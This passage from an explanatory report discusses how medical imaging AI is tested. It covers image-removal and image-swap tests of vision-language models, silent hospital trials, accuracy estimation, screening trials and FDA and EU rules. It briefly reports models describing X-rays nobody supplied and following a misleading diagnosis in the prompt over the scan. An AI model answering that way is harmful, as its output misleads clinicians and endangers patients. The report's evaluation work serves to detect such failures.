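GPT-5.4 could have scored 99.6% by repeating the diagnosis in the prompt, so that score is not evidence of skill. When the prompt gave a wrong diagnosis, it scored 44.5%, which shows how often it followed the scan instead of the text. Neuro-VL's score fell by only about five points, so its answers must depend mostly on the scan.

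Neuro-VL was trained on false assumptions of this kind, which gives it an advantage like that of a model trained on the same alterations used in a stress test. Handling them correctly is still useful, because doctors do send scans with a mistaken suspicion. The accuracy figures may overstate performance more than the misleading-prompt results do. Where a dataset came with outlined lesions, Zhao and colleagues asked only about scans with lesions larger than the dataset's median, which are easier to find. They also used only stored scans, and plan a study with new patients.

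### When relying on the text is reasonable

A defender of these models could reply that doctors use the text too. A radiologist who reads that a patient has a fever and a cough rightly considers pneumonia more likely before opening the X-ray. In terms of odds,

odds after the image = odds from the text × likelihood ratio of the image

where the likelihood ratio is how much more often such an image occurs with the disease than without it. If the history makes pneumonia an even bet and a clear X-ray has a ratio of 0.2, the odds fall to 0.2 and the probability to 17%. A model that ignores the image stays at 50%. Using the text is therefore no fault in itself, and a high mirage score on questions with rich case histories is partly a sign of medical knowledge. The fault lies in failing to move when the image changes, which is why swaps and misleading prompts are better tests than removal.

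The reply doesn't excuse all of the models' behavior. Patients don't come with a list of five possible diagnoses, so skill at exploiting multiple-choice options is useless in a clinic. Medical knowledge also doesn't justify describing an X-ray that nobody supplied.

The hardest case is a model that receives the radiologist's report along with the image. *ModaLens* (2026) tested MedGemma-27B on 3,199 chest X-ray cases, replacing each image with one from another examination. This changed 4.26% of the answers when the model had the report and 20.94% when it did not. Relying on the report is usually sensible, and most replacements came from the same patient, so many answers should not have changed. But a hospital has little reason to expect the model to catch errors in reports.

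Other evidence suggests that models have trouble mainly with reading the image. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of chest imaging in which model accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when experts supplied written descriptions of the images. Such a model could help a radiologist who describes the findings well but be of little use to a patient who uploads a scan.

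Quiz scores can understate or overstate how well a model would do in daily work. Datta and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so a model that fails half of them might do well on routine ones. But every case in the first version of RadLE has a diagnosis to find, whereas many hospital scans are normal. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the main weakness of the models that used the image was false alarms, which a quiz without normal scans can't reveal.

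Companies replace models so quickly that GPT-5's 30% score on the first RadLE was out of date within months. But newer versions don't necessarily use images more reliably. Without the images, GPT-4o usually refused to answer the 175 NEJM questions, while its successor, GPT-5, guessed. Asadi and colleagues also found higher mirage rates in some newer models than in the versions they replaced.

The swap test itself doesn't go out of date. It needs X-rays with known findings and a few thousand questions. It doesn't require access to the model's weights, so a hospital can run it on a commercial product. The hospital can use its own images, which the developer is unlikely to have trained on, and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model.

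## Testing at the hospital before results reach clinicians

A model can pass every test described so far and still fail when a hospital connects it to its own scanners and image archive. In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on current patients but hides the output from the people giving care. Patients get the usual treatment, so the model's mistakes can't harm them. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) places this step between developing a model and the first study in which it influences treatment.

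### The steps of a silent trial

Staff first connect the model to the hospital's image archive, known as a PACS, and write rules for which images it should receive, such as all frontal chest X-rays of adults. The software must identify those images from labels added by scanners and technicians, wait until the examination is complete, and convert the files to the format the model requires. Running a few stored examinations through the installed copy is a useful way to check that it reproduces the original model's outputs. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, send ten such examinations with each model because they had seen different versions of a common software library process the same images differently.

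Next, the team hides the model's output from clinicians and logs each answer, the time it took, the model's version and any failure. Hiding the output also keeps it from influencing the radiologist's report, which might later serve as the reference standard.

The reference standard comes from ordinary care, such as biopsies and follow-up visits. Clinicians can't see the model's results and so don't investigate patients because of them, which means a tumour that only the model detected counts as a false alarm unless a later examination finds it. Experts should review at least a sample of the cases where the model and the radiologist disagree. They also need a rule for what to do if they find an overlooked cancer, because withholding the finding to preserve the trial would be indefensible.

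The team then compares the results with limits it set before the trial. Here is an invented example for a chest X-ray model:

| Measure | Limit set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible X-rays that received an answer | at least 98% | 96.5% |
| Answers within ten minutes | at least 95% | 97% |
| Patients flagged | 8% to 14% | 12% |
| Sensitivity, lower end of the 95% interval | at least 80% | 85% (125 of 139 found) |

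The model is accurate enough, but the hospital should not proceed until it knows why the model returned no result for 3.5% of the X-rays. If most of these were portable X-rays of very ill patients, the model would be unavailable on the ward that needs it most. After fixing the problem, the team repeats the trial on new patients.

The first three results are available within days, but measuring sensitivity takes much longer. At 100 X-rays a day and a prevalence of 2%, finding 139 patients with the disease takes about 70 days, and follow-up takes months more.

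### A model that failed because of a file format

Kwong and colleagues tested a model that used kidney ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, but 0.50 when they ran it silently at a children's hospital in Toronto from August to December 2020. In the silent run, the model classified every kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 0%.

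The researchers first suspected that the low AUC came from differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and differed in which kidney was affected. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. JPEG alters pixel values slightly to save space, while PNG keeps them exact. When they saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUC rose to 0.84. More testing on the original data could not have revealed this fault, because those images were already JPEGs.

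The threshold, set to give 90% sensitivity, was still wrong. On the converted images, sensitivity was 99% and specificity only 26%, so the model flagged about three quarters of the kidneys that were not obstructed. These patients were also unsuitable for the final test because the team had used their data to find the fault. The team then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial, with 711 kidney examinations from 202 patients. The AUC was 0.92, sensitivity 99% and specificity 52%.

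The subgroup check was less informative than it looks because the second trial included only six examinations of obstructed kidneys in girls. A version of the model that also used age and side identified all six, a sensitivity of 100%, but the Agresti-Coull interval runs from roughly 55% to 100%.

### PACS-AI at the Montreal Heart Institute

PACS-AI is open-source software that connects models to a hospital's archive, and six Canadian sites have installed it. It usually checks the archive every 60 seconds, copies suitable examinations to a local server and sends them to the right model. A hospital can hide the model's output or show it in the image viewer its doctors already use. Kadoury and colleagues require every model to pass a silent phase before doctors see its output.

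The Montreal Heart Institute uses three models on angiograms, X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. One, CathEF, estimates how well the heart's left side pumps, and another, DeepRV, does the same for the right side. Between June 6 and July 22, 2026, the software started 607 analyses of 413 examinations. Of these analyses, 515 finished and 92 (15.2%) failed. All 92 failed because the files retrieved from the archive did not include the diagnostic video the model needs.

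Researchers assembling a dataset would probably have left such examinations out, but a live system has to detect them. PACS-AI rejected them before the model ran, and it displayed the reason. A system without this check might have analysed whatever video it found and produced a plausible number. The medical importance of the 92 failures depends on whether those patients had a usable video stored elsewhere. If they did, the rules for finding images need repair. Otherwise, PACS-AI was correct to reject the examinations.

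Clinicians' ratings revealed other faults. Over 13 weeks they rated 638 reports, 498 of them (78.1%) positively. The 140 negative ratings included 41 for a missed finding, 19 for using the wrong images or the wrong side of the body, and 14 for delay. Clinicians rated only 14.9% of the reports and, as Kadoury and colleagues point out, looked more often at flagged and disputed cases, so the 78.1% is not an estimate of accuracy.

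In 207 patients at two hospitals, CathEF detected reduced heart pumping with an AUC of 0.84 when compared with a heart ultrasound done within seven days. It did worse when the ultrasound came more than two days later. Heart function can change within days of a heart attack, so some results counted as errors may have been correct when the model produced them.

DeepRV's live result needs more caution. In *Automated assessment of right ventricular systolic function from coronary angiograms*, Fawzi, Menkovic and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 0.80 on internal test data, 0.75 at a hospital in San Francisco and 0.83 in live use on 82 patients treated for a heart attack in Montreal. A model would not usually do best in live use, and the interval for the 82 patients is wide (0.71 to 0.93). The researchers tried videos from before and after treatment. The 0.83 comes from the videos taken after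 treatment, although they had trained the model only on videos taken before it. Kadoury and colleagues list an AUC of 0.65 for DeepRV in patients with this type of heart attack. A further silent trial on new patients, with the type of video fixed in advance, would show which figure is closer to DeepRV's true performance.

Several other models did not reach a silent trial. An audit found that the heart-ultrasound models lacked files they needed to run, including those for recognising which view of the heart an image shows. The documentation for another model named the wrong type of scan.

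### Estimating accuracy before the diagnoses arrive

A hospital may not want to wait months to learn that a model is failing. Some methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence alone, meaning the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. The simplest method uses the average confidence as its estimate, but neural networks are usually overconfident, so the estimate is usually too high.

Average thresholded confidence corrects for this with a cut-off t, which the analyst chooses on labelled cases so that

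share of labelled cases with confidence above t = accuracy on labelled cases

For new cases without diagnoses, the estimate is then

estimated accuracy = share of new cases with confidence above t

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled X-rays. The cut-off is the confidence level that the model exceeds on exactly 900 of the 1,000, say 0.70. If the model exceeds 0.70 on 1,640 of the first 2,000 live X-rays, its estimated accuracy is 82%, down from 90%, and the hospital has a reason to investigate.

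On the labelled cases, the number of wrong answers above the cut-off equals the number of right answers below it, so the two cancel out. The method assumes that they will also cancel out on the new cases. If a new scanner makes the model wrong more often but no less confident, the estimate stays at 90% while accuracy falls. The melanoma classifier that was as confident about unfamiliar skin diseases as about real melanomas would cause this problem.

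Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, improved the method in two ways. They chose a separate cut-off for each possible answer, because models tend to be overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones. They also averaged several estimates of accuracy. For a skin-lesion model tested on seven outside collections, the average error in estimated accuracy was 20.8 percentage points using average confidence alone, 8.3 with a single cut-off, 6.0 with separate cut-offs and 3.9 with the averaged estimates.

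The researchers also estimated how well other models outlined organs and lesions on MRI scans, measured as overlap with an expert's outline on a scale from 0 to 100. They used both artificially altered scans and real scans from other machines or hospitals:

| Task | Average error, altered scans | Average error, real outside scans |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Prostate | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions | 2.1 | 25.5 |

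The study's most important result is for brain lesions. The estimates were nearly perfect on scans artificially altered in 83 ways, but they were off by 25 points on real scans from 12 other machines, which would make a failing model look acceptable. A hospital that tested only on the altered scans would have had no warning of this failure. The paper's headline figure also obscures it, because it is an average error of 7.7 across prostate and brain scans together.

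Accuracy is also the easiest measure to estimate. Across the skin-lesion task and two collections of everyday photographs, estimates were off by an average of 3.1 points for accuracy, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for positive predictive value, and the last two measures matter most to a screening clinic.

Li and colleagues designed the method for acquisition shifts, such as a new scanner, but it can fail there too, as it did on the brain scans. They warn against relying on it when the patients differ from those in the labelled data or when the two places label disease differently. The method tolerates moderate changes in prevalence better. They recommend checking a small labelled sample whenever the estimate falls below the hospital's limit or the estimates disagree. Because the method can fail, a high estimate is not a good reason to stop collecting diagnoses.

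### Google's retinal screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy is the best-known example of how testing on stored images differs from use in a working clinic. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the system on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. For disease that needs a referral, the system had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 74% and 98% for human graders. The test included only photographs clear enough to grade.

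Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use Google's AI system for diabetic eye disease at 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, which limited how many patients a clinic could screen in a day.

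The stored photographs could not have shown how often the system would reject an image, because the researchers had excluded the unusable ones. If one image in five gets no answer and the rejected images are as likely to show disease as the rest, the system correctly flags about 78% (0.8 × 97%) of the images that should lead to a referral. The clinics told patients whose images were rejected to come back, which is hard on someone who loses a day's pay to do so. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that Beede, a user-experience researcher at Google, recommended evaluating such systems in real clinics before their widespread use.

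The system did well in later studies. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, where the system gave results immediately and retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. For sight-threatening disease, the system's sensitivity was 91.4% and the specialists' was 84.8%, while specificity was almost the same (95.4% and 95.5%). The study excluded people whose eyes the staff could not photograph. Image quality remained a problem, and Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* puts the share of images rejected in Thailand at 8% to 39%.

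In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 whom clinics had already screened with the algorithm. Sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and specificity was 96.4%. The algorithm graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so none of those patients received an all-clear.

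### How clinicians respond

A silent trial can't show how doctors will respond to the model's results, because the results are hidden from them. Once the model is in use, doctors may ignore a correct warning, accept a wrong one, or read an image less carefully after the model has classified it as normal.

Fawzi and colleagues tried to measure this for DeepRV with 200 stored examinations, which three cardiologists and a medical student read with and without the model's answer. The cardiologists' accuracy rose from 72.1% to 77.6% and the student's from 43.5% to 64.0%. The model alone scored 79.5%, so all four readers would have scored higher by copying it. But accuracy is a poor measure here because only 40 of the 200 patients had reduced function, so calling everyone normal would have scored 80%. People may also behave differently in a reading test than in an operating room, where a wrong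 answer has consequences.

Mammography has better evidence. A common proposal is to have a program sort the images so that two radiologists read only the suspicious ones. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 stored examinations in which such a scheme would have cut radiologists' readings by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The radiologists made their readings without seeing the program's scores, so this calculation doesn't show whether they would read differently if they knew the program had rated an image low risk.

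The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI and radiologists working together in breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading, in which a program scored each mammogram. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could see the program's marks. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI group had 44% fewer readings and more cancers found at screening (338 compared with 262). False-positive rates were similar, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% with standard reading.

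Gommers and colleagues published the main result, on interval cancers, in 2026. These are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next invitation. There were 82 in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the standard-reading group (1.76 per 1,000). The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI, just within the limit of 20% more that the researchers had set in advance. This is good evidence that the scheme is not much worse than standard reading, but weak evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

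The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer found between screenings. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening would have found anyway, and finding them early could still help those women. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The next round of screening should help distinguish between these two kinds of cancer.

Trials like this are rare, partly because they are expensive, as *AI as an intervention* notes. Only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices cleared in the United States were linked to a registered prospective trial, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026). *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found positive main results in 70 of 86 published trials (81%),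 though trials with unfavourable results may be less likely to be published.

### Should every hospital keep testing?

Youssef and colleagues argued in 2023, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, that testing a model at other hospitals does not show whether it will work at the hospital that plans to use it, because a model can work at some hospitals and fail at others. Even good local results go out of date when scanners, patients or treatments change, so Youssef and colleagues want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it and to repeat the test regularly. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, likewise see a major gap in local evidence of performance, fairness and safety, and propose silent trials to fill it.

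The mammography program in Grampian strongly supports testing at the hospital, since no study at another hospital would have predicted both its excessive recall rate and the jump after a software upgrade. The Indian audit shows that repeated checks are feasible on a large scale, at least for a company with Google's resources.

Cost is the obvious objection to testing at the hospital. Each PACS-AI site needs its own connection to the archive and a graphics processor with at least 48 gigabytes of memory. Kadoury and colleagues also found running the system day to day harder than working on the models, and four of their six sites still use the software mainly on stored images. Hospitals would also have to work out much of the procedure themselves, since *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found no standard method for silent evaluation and little evidence of how hospitals monitor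 or retire models in practice.

Even with enough money, small hospitals can struggle to collect enough cancer cases to test a model promptly. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year and finds cancer in 0.79% of them, the rate in the London mammography study, sees 79 cancers a year. It would need about 21 months to collect the 139 required for a reasonable estimate of sensitivity, and the company might well have replaced the model by then. Frequent testing also raises false alarms. If 100 hospitals test a stable model every three months at the usual 5% significance level, about 19 of them will get at least one false alarm within a year.

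Local results are also hard to compare. If one product has a sensitivity of 92% at one hospital and another has 85% at a different hospital, the gap may reflect different patients or a stricter reference standard, so a buyer can't use these figures to choose between the products. Independent comparisons on the same images, like the Dutch and American ones described earlier, are a better guide. They also spare hundreds of hospitals from each having to discover that a product is poor. Local testing is therefore necessary, but it is a poor substitute for external validation.

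Hospitals could shorten the test by following one protocol and pooling their results. PACS-AI makes this easier because the same packaged model can run on several hospitals' archives without images leaving them. Ten clinics of the size above would see 139 cancers in about two months. The pooled sensitivity could still hide a failure at one clinic, so each clinic would also have to monitor measures it can estimate quickly on its own, such as the share of women flagged and the share of images for which the model gives no answer.

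## What regulators require and what evidence cleared devices have

The United States and the European Union both regulate diagnostic imaging software as a medical device, so a company must meet device rules before it can sell the software to hospitals. Both sets of rules require evidence that the product works, but neither has a general requirement for stress tests. The public usually sees only a short summary of what the company submitted.

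### The 510(k) route

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which devices companies may sell. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices can go through the De Novo process. Nearly all AI products take an easier route, 510(k) clearance. In *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues counted 1,016 authorised AI devices, 96.5% of which had come through 510(k).

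In a 510(k) submission, the company names a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the product is as safe and effective as the predicate. For image software, the evidence usually includes a performance test on stored images, and the law does not generally require a trial on new patients.

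Since the standard is a comparison, small losses could add up. If reviewers accepted five products in a row, each with a sensitivity two percentage points below its predicate's, sensitivity would fall from 90% to 80%. Borfitz (2026), in *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices*, describes how the research group MIT Critical Data tried to trace such chains of predicates. One recent clearance led back to a product already on sale in 1976, when the modern device rules took effect. Loganathan and colleagues cite a finding that up to a third of the predicates for AI devices contain no AI. A long chain makes "equivalent" hard to interpret, but it doesn't prove that the newest product is bad, because reviewers also look at its own test results.

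### What the FDA asks of test data

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance describing the evidence it wants for AI devices. FDA guidance is not binding, but a company that doesn't follow it has to convince the reviewers another way.

In the draft, the FDA recommends keeping test data away from the model's developers. The test data should generally come from different sites than the development data, which makes the test an external validation. The FDA says a single site is usually not enough and at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate". But if a model fails at one hospital in five, a test at three randomly chosen hospitals will miss the problem about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

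Under the draft, companies should also report performance separately by patient characteristics, site and imaging equipment. A breakdown by equipment could have exposed the problem in the Swiss mammography study, where a single threshold worked very differently on different makers' machines. Companies should also report confidence intervals and results at each decision threshold the product offers, and describe any differences between the version tested and the version on sale.

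The draft also warns about shortcuts, such as a dataset in which one instrument took all the images of diseased patients, or melanoma photographs that include a ruler. It notes that a shortcut is especially hard to detect when the test data share it, as with chest drains, which doctors use in every hospital.

Some of what regulators ask for comes close to stress testing. The FDA says that repeatability studies, which check whether a device gives the same output when someone repeats the measurement, can help reviewers judge how uncertain its results are. Binding regulations for several types of radiology software also require enough test cases to estimate performance in each important group, including groups defined by how the images were taken. But companies have no general legal duty to test their models on rotated or blurred images, counterfactual images or adversarial examples.

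A company that changes a cleared device, for example by retraining its model, normally needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Alternatively, it can prepare a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make those changes without another submission. The final guidance on these plans dates from August 18, 2025, according to the National Law Review. Such a plan could let a company adapt its model quickly to a new scanner, but the safety of the update depends on the tests in the plan. If the company checks every update on the same test set, that set will gradually lose the independence that the FDA asks for.

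### What changed in 2026

The FDA had still not finalised its January 2025 draft guidance in October 2026. MedTech Dive reported that, for fiscal 2026, the agency had listed it among documents to finish if resources allowed. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance under which fewer programs that advise doctors are regulated as devices (Mondaq, *"Deregulation" On The Menu*, 2026). This makes little difference to diagnostic imaging, because software that analyses a medical image still counts as a device. The day after issuing the new guidance, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, which did cover imaging software.

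Harrison.ai, the company behind the radiology model that passed a mock specialist exam, sought a larger change that did not take effect. In October 2025, it asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions, including programs that detect or diagnose suspected cancer and programs that move urgent scans up the queue. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* explains that any company with one cleared product of this kind could have launched a similar one without a submission. Part of the evaluation would have taken place after the product went on sale.

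The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption on April 1, 2026. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, summarises the agency's 16-page reply, which contains some of the best public evidence that review catches problems. The agency looked at every submission it had cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had put each one on hold, partly because of deficiencies in the performance tests or their results. Many came from companies that already had a similar product on the market. One product code may not be typical, but the finding contradicts the idea that a company with one clearance can be trusted to test its next product properly.

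The FDA also rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would easily notice a faulty program. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy. According to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review), the agency also cited the limits of monitoring products after sale.

Vision-language models raise a different difficulty, because nobody can test every question a user might ask. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and invited comments. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that the proposed approach borrows from the way doctors qualify. The company would first test the device's knowledge, safety and communication on benchmarks, then confirm that it works in clinical conditions.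 Evidence for the second stage could range from stored patient data or a silent trial ("shadow deployment") to a prospective study. If the FDA adopted this approach, silent trials would become an official option for testing such devices, but not a requirement. The benchmark stage would need image swaps or a similar check, since models can answer many medical quiz questions without the images.

The paper doesn't commit the FDA to anything. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. It warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful products.

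### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Software that supplies information for diagnosis falls into class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause, so its manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices. The manufacturer must present a clinical evaluation and keep collecting evidence after the product goes on sale. Some products certified or declared under the older rules can stay on the market until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, if they meet certain conditions.

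The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess, a group that covers most diagnostic imaging software. Article 10 requires test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the patients and setting where the system will be used. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and as much resilience as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It also requires measures against adversarial examples where appropriate.

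Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closer to requiring stress tests than the American rules do, but it requires companies to achieve robustness without specifying how to test for it. A company could use altered images, scans from several machines or some other method. Technical standards could make the requirement more specific.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as August 2, 2028, so companies need to check the current text before relying on the 2027 date.

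Loganathan and colleagues say that the EU's risk-based framework has led to fewer approvals of AI devices there in recent years. The AI Act's duties for medical devices did not yet apply, so they can't have directly caused this. The device regulation is a more plausible cause.

### What the public records show

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind most clearances. Among the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023, 46.7% omitted the study design, 81.6% omitted the number of test sites and 95.5% omitted patient demographics. Only 24.0% included the device's sensitivity. Hospitals could rarely tell from a summary whether a device had been tested on patients like their own.

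Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 people. If half of them had the disease and the product found 90% of the cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would extend about five percentage points each way. In a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the patients, it would extend about 15 points each way.

Reporting has improved in some respects. The share of devices with reported results for separate demographic groups rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterwards. If the summary doesn't mention a test, the company may still have done it, because the summary is much shorter than the submission.

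Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched the FDA's summary pages for clinical trial registration numbers, covering every AI device on the market by December 5, 2025. They found trials for 34 devices. Of these, twelve had results posted in the trial registry, and three had a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome, such as death or serious illness. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices (0.3%) had trials, compared with 31 of the 298 devices in all other fields (10.4%).

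How much evidence there seems to be depends on what one counts. RAPS (2025), the news service of a society of regulatory professionals, reports on a study that counted clinical performance studies of any kind:

| Evidence | Share of AI devices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any clinical performance study at clearance | 55.9% of 903 | RAPS |
| Summary mentions prospective validation | under 20% of 1,016 | Loganathan and colleagues |
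| Linked to a registered trial | 2.5% of 1,357 | Abulibdeh and colleagues |
| Trial with a patient outcome as its main measure | 0.2% of 1,357 | Abulibdeh and colleagues |

The two lowest figures probably miss some trials, because a trial that began after clearance, or that hospitals ran without the manufacturer, is unlikely to appear on an FDA summary page. This may be why companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials found. The search could easily overlook a study like MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial. The count of prospective trials, however, may be too high. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe all 34 trials as prospective in their headline result, but their breakdown lists four as retrospective.

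Even among the 34 registered trials, 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure as their main endpoint, and only nine reported any results by subgroup. Subgroup results are often missing from the published validation studies too.

### What recalls can and can't show

If weak testing lets bad products through, companies might recall those products more often. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events for 60 devices, and 43.4% of the events came within a year of clearance.

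Many AI devices were new, so late recalls had not had time to happen, which inflates the share of recalls that came early. Lee and colleagues also ran an analysis that accounts for this. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall within a year of clearance, another 3.1% in the next two years, and 1.7% in the two years after that. The risk therefore seems to be highest soon after clearance.

Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020, but not for whether the device was software alone or a whole machine. The FDA's list of AI devices includes scanners with some AI inside. A scanner has many parts that can break, and its maker may see no need for a clinical study of a feature that sharpens the picture.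 Scanners could therefore have more recalls and less validation even if validation does not prevent recalls. The same explanation might account for why publicly traded companies, which made 53% of the devices, had 92% of the recalls.

A later analysis of 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024, found a weaker link between missing study information and recalls. Devices with no information about clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 39% higher at any given time than devices with published studies (hazard ratio 1.39, 95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52). If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that interval, which includes a recall rate 16% lower, no difference, and a rate three and a half times as high. With only 43 recalled devices, a more precise estimate was unlikely. The earlier study's odds ratio of 2.8 is a slightly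 different measure, but an effect of that size would also fit within the interval.

Even a firm link would provide little evidence about diagnostic accuracy. Recalls of the 691 devices mentioned above included one for lubricating grease that could leave marks on head scans and another for a probe handle that might crack. One device accounted for 27 of the 113 recalls. Low sensitivity was the example reason given for only one of the 40 recalled devices. Lee and colleagues classified 109 of their 182 events as "diagnostic or measurement errors", but this category is broad and relies on the manufacturers' own explanations.

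Missed diagnoses rarely lead to a recall because few people notice them. If a program's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at a hospital that sees 100 cancers a year, it misses ten more cancers a year. Those cases are spread across months and several radiologists, and each looks like an ordinary difficult case. By contrast, users quickly report a program that fails to start. Companies can also fix a fault with a software update without calling it a recall. A product with no recalls may be accurate, may have few users, or may be making errors that no one has noticed.

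### Replies to the critics

Regulators see more evidence than the public does, as Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge. Companies submit unpublished test results and have to report serious incidents, and the holds on radiology submissions show that reviewers object to weak tests. This is good reason not to conclude that 97.5% of AI devices are untested. But the unpublished results are less help to a hospital, which can't check them against its own patients and scanners.

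Many tools on the FDA's list also carry little risk. Requiring a trial with death as the main outcome would be unreasonable for software that measures liver size. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the devices by risk, so the denominator of their 0.2% includes many that need no such trial. But even if only one device in ten needed one, the three devices would still be about 2% of that group. The study also had no comparison group of devices without AI, which may have equally little evidence.

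Trials are also slow. MASAI's main result came out in 2026, three years after its first safety results, and a company can release several versions of a program in that time. Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. They instead propose tests on varied stored data before clearance, prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and trials of at least 2,000 patients afterwards.

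Those numbers would be too small for screening. At a prevalence of 2%, a study of 500 patients includes about ten with the disease. A trial of 2,000 women with MASAI's rates would have about three cancers between screening rounds, far too few to compare two groups. For rare outcomes, it may be more realistic to require good external validation before sale and pool results from many hospitals later. Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the recall study, suggested to MedTech Dive that clearance could lapse after five years if a product still has no public clinical data or other proof that it works in practice. That would give companies both time and a reason to collect evidence.

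Outcome trials take a long time, so a company may reasonably not have one when it submits a device for clearance. But it already has the study design and the patients' ages by then, so it has no good reason to leave them out of the summary.

### What buyers and professional bodies ask for

Radiologists' organisations have mostly argued for keeping review before sale. In its comments on the Harrison.ai petition, the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that prospective trials of AI devices are scarce and that the proposed exemption would have covered new products as well as small changes to old ones. The American College of Radiology asked the FDA to ensure safety and effectiveness, and proposed changes to the plan in case it went ahead.

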